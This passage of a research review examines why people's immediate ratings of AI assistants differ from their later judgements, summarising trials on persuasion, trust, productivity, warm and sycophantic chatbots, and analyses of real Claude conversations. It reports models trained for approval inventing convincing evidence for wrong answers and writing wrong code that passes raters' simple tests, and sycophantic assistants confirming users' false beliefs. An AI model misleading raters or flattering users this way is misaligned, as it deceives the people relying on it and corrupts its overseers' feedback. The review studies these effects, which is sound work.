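In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage several thousand words long, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write their own tests and run the code.

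The researchers compared each model before and after training it to win approval. For the reading task, they used two preference models trained on human judgements, one on general chatbot comparisons and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Training signal | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
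|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised preference model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while correctness hardly improved. The raters put in no less effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on the programs written after training, compared with 540 on those written before. With the specialised preference model, their verdicts on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

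Wen and colleagues looked at the answers to see why. After training, the models backed wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the raters thought of. When the researchers instead trained models on whether answers were really correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often.

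Mispredicted feelings can't explain these results, because the raters earned more for correct verdicts and had no reason to consider whether they would enjoy an answer later. The study is about the user's confidence that an answer is right (p in the notation of the rating gap). It has no second rating or measure of satisfaction.

Later work has cast doubt on the explanation of how the models became misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code drastically shortened the reading passages. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models didn't see the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

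Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general preference model with a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; after the original training, it was roughly 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the preference model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the preference model's scores rose, however, so the original result also depended on other details of the set-up.

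Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, because real raters also work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper hadn't mentioned this, and they consider it a bug. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the other two models or repeat the study with human raters.

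The human results still show that people with a few minutes to check can approve many more wrong answers when those answers are more persuasive, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models this persuasive. The re-run also gives some support to the explanation that people could not check the answers, because giving both the assistant and the preference model the text they needed made a large difference to accuracy, and no one's feelings were involved.

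### Advisers that were always wrong

Wen's raters judged each answer once, but people who use the same assistant every day might learn from experience how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

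| | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: participants learn the correct answer each time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: participants never learn it | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: participants learn the correct answer each time | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: participants never learn it | 38% | not tested | 48% |

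The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly decided who received feedback, and the result was similar. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong adviser about as readily as the always-right one (38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). Four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce how often people followed the adviser, because nobody had told them the answers were wrong.

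Switching rates were lower in the third experiment because people were harder to sway on the final question. It was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Even so, 67% of people gave up their correct answer after an adviser with a perfect record told them to. Feedback had shown them how reliable the adviser had been so far, but they had no way to check its current advice.

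People did notice some errors without being told. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which covered questions they felt sure about, the adviser persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But those who received no feedback didn't become less willing to follow a bad adviser later. Someone can reject one claim because it contradicts what she knows and still trust the adviser on the next question.

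These percentages measure reliance, not satisfaction. A user may follow an adviser she finds irritating, or rate a friendly one highly and ignore its advice. The closest thing to a rating is a question in the final survey, which asked participants how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-wrong adviser averaged 2.5 in the first experiment, with feedback, and 3.9 in the second, without it. The always-right adviser averaged 4.1 and 4.5.

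In the first experiment, participants also found the always-wrong adviser less likeable than the others. This suggests that learning about errors can change how people feel about an assistant as well as what they believe about its answers. Both changes may therefore contribute to a fall in satisfaction after a reveal, even when the reveal is purely factual.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and everyone received feedback. Across conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The AI was already this persuasive in its first conversation, before it had a track record. People seem to start with a lot of trust in an AI adviser and lose it if they discover errors, as one would expect if immediate ratings start too high.

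These experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. Few assistants are wrong every time, and the researchers had told this one to be as persuasive as possible. Participants also got unusually good feedback, learning the correct answer immediately after each conversation, whereas the designer had to wait eight months for hers. Because the questions were puzzles with little personal importance, the results don't show how people would react to advice about something they care about, or whether they could predict that reaction.

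### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that people can fail to notice when an assistant slows them down, so real work may not supply the feedback that Jones and colleagues withheld.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude models from early 2025, which are now long out of date.

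| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and the error shrank by only four points after they did the work. They had enough data, since the measured times came from their own records of how long each task had taken.

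A developer completes each task only once, so she can't compare her time with how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. If she finishes in 119 minutes with AI, she can easily believe it would have taken 150 without it. She learns whether the code works by using it, but the time she saved is closer to a credence attribute, which remains hard to judge even after use.

If these developers had rated the AI for speed before and after the work, both ratings would probably have been high and nearly equal, even though they had seen the results.

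Outsiders made the same mistake. Experts in economics predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%, so wishful thinking about a favourite tool doesn't seem to fully explain the error.

The trial is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers made a forecast for each task but gave a single estimate for the whole study afterwards, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Becker and colleagues warned that the result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would slow these developers down.

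The trial's main results concern time, not satisfaction. Work with an AI assistant may feel easier even when it takes longer, and a developer who gives the assistant a 5 because the work felt easier could be entirely right about her feelings. The trial shows that people can be wrong about a fact after weeks of relevant experience, but not whether the developers correctly predicted how much they would enjoy the work.

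METR's later results make the slowdown look outdated. In February, METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The study was therefore likely to be missing the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

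Developers' belief that AI saves them time is therefore probably closer to the truth than it was in early 2025. The tools may have improved enough to make the old belief correct, without developers getting better at judging how much time they save. METR still cautions that developers' reports of large speedups can be quite unreliable. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work as well as their speed, and warned that respondents have trouble answering complicated numerical questions accurately.

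The difficulty of running the second trial also affects individual users. Someone who sometimes works without AI has at least a rough idea of how long her tasks take unaided. If she starts using AI for every task, her later ratings of the time it saves will depend on an increasingly old memory of working without it.

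## Trials in which feelings change and there is little to check

People can tell whether a conversation was boring without checking any facts. So if their ratings of how engaging a chatbot is change over several weeks, the cause is probably changing feelings rather than mistakes they missed at first. Since 2025, researchers have run several trials in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly, or talked to it once and answered questions weeks later. The conversations were mostly about the participants' own lives.

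These trials are the strongest evidence for the explanation that users mispredict their feelings about AI help, but they don't confirm it. They show that feelings about an assistant can change without users learning any new facts. The researchers didn't ask participants at the start how they expected to feel later, so nobody knows whether the change surprised them.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

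In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged friendship with the user. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was warm and personal, for example with jokes or claims to have feelings, and the other was formal and detached.

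From these pairs they computed a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's internal activity and less likely when subtracted. Before adding the vector, they multiplied it by a dose, which was −1 or −0.5 for the two cold versions and 0.5 or 1 for the two warm ones. The fifth version was the unaltered model.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one version of the chatbot for four weeks. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated British policy. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales.

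| Rating | Average lead of warm versions over cold ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boring to engaging | 7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Dislike to like | 5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Unhelpful to helpful | 0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |

The warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points for engagingness in the first session and by 4 points in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging. The warm versions never led in helpfulness, and helpfulness ratings stayed stable.

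Boredom with the study or stricter standards can't easily explain this pattern, because either would have lowered the ratings of warm and cold versions alike. About 91% of users who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, though in ordinary use bored users might have left.

Late discovery of errors is also a poor explanation, since people who found that a friendly chatbot had misled them would presumably have rated it less helpful. But stable helpfulness ratings don't prove that the warm versions were equally accurate. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants encountered. Helpfulness ratings would also have stayed flat if users never noticed that a warm chatbot was agreeing with their mistakes.

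Helpfulness ratings did fall in one group, the people who discussed personal matters. Compared with the ratings of people who debated policy, theirs fell by a further 0.28 points each session, or about 5 points over the month. They may have run out of problems to discuss, or they may have tried the advice and found that it didn't work. In the second case, the lower ratings would reflect something they had learned about the advice.

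The warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did on average, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. After four weeks, users of the warm and cold versions had practically identical emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either.

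### Habituation and misprediction

Kirk and colleagues measured *habituation*, the weakening of a response as something becomes familiar. A person can habituate to a chatbot's jokes even if she expected to. To find out whether she mispredicted her feelings, researchers would have to ask her on the first day how engaging she expected the twentieth conversation to be. Psychologists have collected such forecasts in the laboratory, but Kirk and colleagues did not collect them in this trial.

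The participants in this trial also rated a new conversation each time and never rated an old one again, so the results contain no rating gap. A score of 77 for a conversation in week four doesn't mean that a score of 80 for a different one in week one was too high, just as a diner who enjoys her tenth visit to a restaurant less than her first may still think the first meal was excellent.

The possible size of the misprediction can still be estimated. If everyone had assumed on the first day that their chatbot would stay just as engaging, users of warm versions would have been about 3 points too optimistic over the next 19 sessions, and users of cold versions nearly 4 points too pessimistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, these errors are about 0.13 and 0.14 points. When Liang and colleagues told shoppers whether their purchases met their requirements, the average rating of the misleading chatbot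 fell by 1.09 points on that scale. The comparison is rough because the shoppers were rating the same service twice.

Errors of 0.13 in one direction and 0.14 in the other would almost cancel across all users, but they could still mislead a developer choosing between a warm assistant and a cold one. In a one-day test, the warm assistant would lead by 11 points in engagingness, but most of that lead would disappear within a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

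They also found that a moderately warm chatbot appealed to people most, while the warmest version put them off. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at a dose of 0.28, already on the warm side but below 0.5, the most appealing dose they tested. A developer who followed immediate ratings would therefore have had a reason to make the model warmer.

Counting how often people return wouldn't necessarily correct this, because people may keep returning to an assistant they enjoy less and less. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew during the month, and faster among users of warm versions, even as they found the chatbot less engaging. For 23% of participants, enjoyment fell while sadness at parting rose. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

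### Personal advice after two or three weeks

People who act on a single piece of advice are in a situation closer to that of the designer or the man with the angry message. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

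Right after the conversation, participants rated it, answered questions about their well-being and said whether they intended to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of them reported whether they had followed it and whether doing so had made them feel better. The two sets of questions differed, so the results don't show how much ratings changed.

About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. People who followed it rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who didn't. In the control group, people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same one-point advantage, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbot's advice on problems helped.

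The well-being questionnaires gave a similar result. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

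These results suggest that feelings do leave something to check, namely whether the advice caused them. A user knows whether she feels better this month, but not how she would have felt if she had ignored the advice, just as METR's developers didn't know how long a task would have taken without AI. So she can be wrong in thinking that the advice made her feel better, even after living with it for weeks. If she later rates the advice highly because she believes it helped, that rating has the same weakness as an immediate rating of an unchecked tax answer.

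The trial also gives little support to the idea that asking for personal advice reliably puts people in an unusually good mood, which they might mistake for a lasting benefit when they rate the advice immediately. People who asked for advice felt worse afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies. This is compatible with the better moods that Heffner and colleagues found after chatbot conversations, if pleasant conversation lifts people's mood more than advice does.

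Participants forecast only whether they would follow the advice, and their stated intention strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. That makes it reasonable to ask them to forecast their feelings too, although people can know what they will do without knowing how they will feel about it afterwards.

### Flattery that did not wear off

Although the friendly chatbot's appeal faded, a later trial suggests that people do not eventually tire of every assistant designed to please them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, but they differed in whether they affirmed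 the user's views, stayed impartial or argued back.

Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, participants rated how helpful it had been, how understood they felt, how good they felt and how likely they were to act on the advice.

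The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the other two on all four measures, and its lead persisted. Users of both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot felt more understood over the weeks, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so growing familiarity with the user can't explain the rise. Users' mood after the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly.

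*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, in which Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Their ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence, and of how close they felt to it, all rose. These trends were the same whether or not the chatbot had information about the user.

| | Conversations | What the researchers varied | How ratings changed |
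|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 in four weeks | How hard the chatbot tried to befriend users | Engagingness fell for warm versions and rose for cold ones |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 in three weeks | Whether it agreed with users | Feeling understood rose with sycophantic and neutral versions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 in five days | What it knew about users | Usefulness, competence and closeness rose |

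Trial length may explain some of the disagreement. At the average rate of change in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions would still have led by about 7 points in the twelfth session, so a three-week trial could easily miss some of the decline. Akbulut and colleagues also left out people who didn't finish. About 10% of those who completed the first session had dropped out by the fifth, and they may have been the ones losing interest.

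The trials also studied different kinds of pleasantness. Jokes and professions of friendship can become repetitive, but agreement may stay welcome for longer because it concerns a new problem each time. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two kinds overlap, since the warmer versions of Llama were also more sycophantic.

Whatever the reason, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood after three weeks than they did at first. If they had expected no change, they would have been too pessimistic. The results therefore contradict the general claim that people rate pleasant assistants too highly at first because the pleasure fades.

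Ibrahim and colleagues did find that users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than users of the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The sycophantic chatbot's users spent about as much time with other people as before, but they had come to feel nearly as understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. The researchers think this comparison made human company less satisfying.

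A user who enjoys an evening with friends slightly less has little reason to suspect that a chatbot is the cause, let alone to lower her rating of what it told her about a colleague two weeks ago. A later rating therefore wouldn't reveal this effect. The researchers could find it only by comparing users like her with people who had used a different chatbot.

### Less satisfaction with an accurate assistant

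A November 2026 trial by Naveed and Fain could be read as evidence that users' feelings lead them away from accurate assistants. They gave each of 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss three policy proposals with, such as a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was moderately sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

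After each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the statement "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" from 1 to 5. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 and the default 4.41. People also trusted the accuracy-first version less and found it less respectful. Yet in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version had ended with the right answer to 82% of the questions, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

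These figures can't show that people prefer inaccuracy, because the researchers measured accuracy on other questions. A proposal for a four-day week can't be checked against a correct answer. Participants may never have seen the accuracy-first version correct a factual error or the default version make one.

Unlike the default, the accuracy-first version was also told to push back directly, leave out unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. People may have disliked the disagreement, the lack of praise or the brevity. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of how the assistant communicated it.

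Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default, although the stronger one abandoned correct answers far more readily. This may be because the default was already quite sycophantic, or because an average of 4.41 on a five-point scale leaves little room for improvement.

Most importantly for the rating gap, nobody rated the conversations again. The accuracy-first version left people less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the default. A participant who found this unpleasant and gave a low rating might be grateful a month later that the chatbot had pointed out a weak argument, in which case her first rating was too low. She might equally remember the chatbot as tiresome, in which case her rating correctly predicted how she would feel.

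In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 other people revise emails using feedback from the same four versions. The emails improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the accuracy-first version and by 0.29 with the default, and the final drafts showed no detectable difference in quality. The default's agreeableness did no measurable harm on this simple task, so a user who preferred it wouldn't necessarily have had reason to regret that.

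### Facts hidden in personal advice

People who attribute the high early ratings to answers users couldn't check have a good reply to all the evidence from personal conversations. Relationship advice contains many factual claims, often about what another person thinks, and users usually can't check these claims either.

Every fact in the draft of the angry message was true. If the assistant had added that the friend kept cancelling because he took the friendship for granted, when the friend had really been looking after his sick father, the man would have felt ashamed on learning the truth a week later. He could have said from the start that he would be ashamed to attack a friend in that situation, so his mistake would have been the same kind as the designer's. A researcher who classed the conversation as "emotional" would wrongly count it as evidence that people mispredict their feelings.

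Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that assistants often give such verdicts on weak grounds. The tests used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with each conflict written from both sides. In 25% of the conflicts, the default model told both sides they were not in the wrong. Even the accuracy-first version did so in 19%, and the strongly sycophantic one in 63%.

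The default gave two verdicts on each conflict, one for each side's version. If only one side of each conflict was in the right, one of the two verdicts was wrong in a quarter of the conflicts, so at least 12% of all its verdicts were mistaken. The true figure could be lower, because some quarrels are nobody's fault. A real user would see only the verdict on her own version, with no sign that the assistant would have taken the other side just as readily. In another set of tests, a language model acting as judge found that the default accepted the assumptions in users' messages without question in about half of its replies, compared with a fifth for the accuracy-first version.

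Such claims are common, but that doesn't prove they caused the changes in the longer trials. Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether flattery had made people less satisfied with their social lives by lowering their opinion of the people they were in conflict with. In an additional study with 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or see that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Repeated conversations might still have this effect. Naveed and Fain summarise an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI did make people more confident in their own side of a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

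The reply is weakest against the main result from Kirk and colleagues, because people could judge directly each day whether a conversation was engaging, without knowing what an absent friend was thinking. It is much stronger for ratings of helpfulness and for reports that advice made someone feel better.

Some errors fit both explanations. Suppose the assistant tells the man that he will feel relieved after sending the message. He trusts this answer, which he can't check, and so mispredicts his feelings. The formula for the rating gap would count this error in the feeling part, but telling him on the first day that most people regret such messages might have prevented it.

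Researchers could separate the effects of hidden facts and changing feelings by studying pairs of friends or colleagues in a real disagreement, combining a reveal with a delay as in the tax example. Participants would first rate the assistant's advice, and then a random half would read the other person's account of the dispute, which is the reveal. The main difficulty is that a friend's account can also arouse sympathy, so researchers couldn't attribute an immediate drop in ratings to the facts alone.

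## Records of real use

An assistant that takes sides in a quarrel can easily be wrong about what the other person is thinking, and the same weakness appears in records of real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort what users believed, valued or did. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common subject was another person's state of mind. In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already suspected more often than it made things up, which it rarely did.

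The people in these records had real partners, jobs and money at stake, unlike those in most of the experiments. But users were not randomly assigned to learn that an answer was wrong, so a pattern in the records can fit one explanation without ruling out the other.

### Users who believed and users who regretted

Sharma and colleagues also studied 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, a user with some common symptoms worries that she has a rare disease. If Claude confirms her diagnosis without caveats, the risk to her beliefs is severe.

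The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user announcing a new false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a value she then disowned | Well below average |
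| Signs that the user had acted against her own values or judgement | Well below average |

Both explanations of the rating gap fit cases in this table. Users who have adopted a false belief without knowing it are like the designer before the tax office wrote to her. They have nothing to regret yet, so they have no reason to give a thumbs-down. Users who acted against their own judgement seem more like the man with the angry message. Many had sent messages written by Claude to romantic partners or relatives, and then told Claude things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

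Bad consequences alone don't seem to have made users regret a conversation. In the larger sample of 1.5 million, the researchers describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate falsehoods, for example that the police were watching them. Some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, yet most still believed what Claude had confirmed. Anthropic's summary says that users tend to rate risky conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them, but that users who acted on false beliefs, as these had, kept rating their conversations favourably. The users who gave low ratings, unlike these, had recognised a mistake.

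We would expect this if people who hold false beliefs rarely discover they are wrong. Someone who accuses a friend of spying and loses him can easily take the loss as further proof that he was a spy.

### How the definitions shaped the ratings

The low ratings are less informative than they look, because regret was part of the definition. The classifier counted a conversation as an action against the user's own values only if there was evidence that the user had acted because of the AI, and that she either regretted or resented the action or recognised that it didn't reflect her own judgement. The rule for values was similar. The classifier read the conversation only up to the message that the user rated, so she had usually expressed her regret before she rated it. If she had just written "you made me do stupid things", her thumbs-down adds very little information.

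In an invented example, a thousand people send a message that Claude drafted. Of these, 800 are happy with the result, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up. The other 200 regret sending it, and only 20% of them give one. The thumbs-up rate among all thousand is 76%, a little below Claude's average. If the classifier counts only those with regrets, the rate is 20%. That figure measures how people rate an assistant after they regret its help, not how often acting on its help leads to regret.

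The high ratings for false beliefs have the opposite problem. The classifier's instructions listed statements such as "thanks for opening my eyes" and "I'm convinced now" as evidence that a user had adopted a belief. People who thank an assistant are presumably more likely than others to give it a thumbs-up. The classifier would not have counted someone who accepted a false medical claim without saying so.

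The classifier's rules also make the comparison between the groups hard to interpret. The classifier didn't count regret over a factual error as regret over an action or a value. If the designer had returned to the conversation to say she felt foolish for believing Claude about the suit, the classifier would have put her among the users with false beliefs, alongside people who still believed what Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues report one thumbs-up rate for the whole group. Comparing users who had discovered the error with those who hadn't would be a much better test of whether discovery lowers ratings.

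Some users regretted a message after the recipient blocked or rejected them, which doesn't necessarily show that they mispredicted their own feelings. A man who expected a warm reply and got blocked was wrong about the recipient, but may have known exactly how being blocked would feel. Regret expressed in phrases like "it wasn't me" is closer to affective misprediction, but the researchers didn't separate the two kinds of regret. They also counted users who regretted relying on Claude at all.

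### One rating for each conversation

Anthropic's summary describes a gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. The ratings can't measure that gap because the comparison is between different people. A user who later regretted a message may have doubted the draft when she first read it, in which case her opinion hardly changed. To measure the change, the researchers would need her rating of the draft before she sent it as well as her later one.

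The users who give ratings are also self-selected, and may be especially likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Regret is recorded only if the user returns to the same conversation to tell Claude about it, and many people would rather tell a friend. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in about one in 2,100, and signs that the user had taken an action they regretted in about one in 5,600.

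Two other objections are less serious. Users might rate personal conversations, which carry more risk, more generously than coding help, but the patterns were consistent across all subject areas. Timing could also matter, because both thumbs-up ratings and risky conversations became more common during the period. If risky conversations were twice as common from June to October 2025 as in the eight months before, timing alone would give them a thumbs-up rate of about 80.6%, less than one point above the average.

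The researchers then tested whether a preference model also favoured risky answers, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 test conversations in which a user invited Claude to confirm a doubtful belief, pass a moral judgement or make a decision for her. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced up to 32 answers to each, and the preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed as the model chose from more answers. That share would have risen if the model had strongly favoured such answers.

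The preference model didn't amplify the problem, which is somewhat reassuring, but it didn't correct it either. In one test, a tired user with a report to finish asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that ordered her to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the choice to her. Many people would agree with this ranking, since the user had asked for a decision and there is no sign that she would have regretted getting one.

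### Eight people who rated answers twice

The trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues is much smaller, but it has the pairs of ratings that the Claude records lack. Their browser extension, BITE, covered conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, including travel, shopping, homework and relationships. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5, and BITE later showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

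The table covers the 71 conversations, out of 182, that participants rated twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

| Rating | Changed | Went up | Went down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

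On average, every rating got worse. Of the 23 accuracy ratings that changed, 20 went down, which looks like good evidence that users discover errors late. But trust went down 32 times, so in at least 12 cases a user trusted an answer less without rating it less accurate. Something other than a newly noticed error must have caused some of the lost trust.

The largest average drop was in clarity. Only 29 clarity ratings changed, so those must have fallen by about 1.8 points on average. An answer can seem clear until someone tries to follow it and finds that a step is vague. This is different from both learning that a fact is wrong and mispredicting an emotion, but the formula for the rating gap would still count the resulting drop in the feeling part.

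The p-value of 0.068 reported for the drop in clarity probably comes from comparing participants' averages, not the 29 individual changes. If those changes had been independent, the chance of all 29 going in the same direction would have been about one in 270 million. The usual approximation for this test gives 0.068 when only four people's averages changed and all four fell. Comparing averages would be sensible, but this result would mean that a few people produced the whole drop.

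Only the change in trust passed the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.045. With five independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23%. The ratings were probably related to each other, which makes the true chance lower, but this single result is still weak evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

### Why the eight changed their minds

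Interviews with the participants distinguish the two explanations better than the averages do. The researchers found that participants changed their ratings for three reasons: they had used the advice, checked it, or reviewed the original conversation.

Some participants learned more about an answer by running the assistant's code or trying out its ideas. One woman followed a recipe that had looked useful, but parts of it confused her, so she turned to YouTube for help, and she ended up with less food than she expected. She hadn't rated that conversation through BITE, so her case is an example of the process but doesn't explain any number in the table. Another participant used an itinerary to choose attractions and hotels but found it less dependable for hotel prices.

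Others checked answers against websites, other AI models or people they knew. The clearest case is the estate agent whose coworker corrected what ChatGPT had told her about a workplace policy. Her case can be explained without assuming that she mispredicted her feelings. It also shows that finding an error can depend heavily on luck, because she might never have learned that the answer was out of date if she had kept it to herself.

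Checking could also raise a rating, though downward changes were more common in this group. A teaching assistant who had discussed a school project with an AI later read several research papers on the subject, then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy. He seems to have underrated a good answer at first. This is consistent with the explanation that users couldn't check the answers, since someone who can't check an answer may trust it too little as well as too much.

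Going back over the conversation is harder to classify. To judge an answer again, participants had to remember what they had asked, which parts they had used and what had happened next. The woman who tried the recipe said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her, and she decided that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". She might have learned how far to trust the assistant's praise, or she might have become a stricter judge. Either way, the study helped to change her opinion. Participants filled in a survey every day, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much the ratings would have fallen without those surveys.

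### What BITE could not detect

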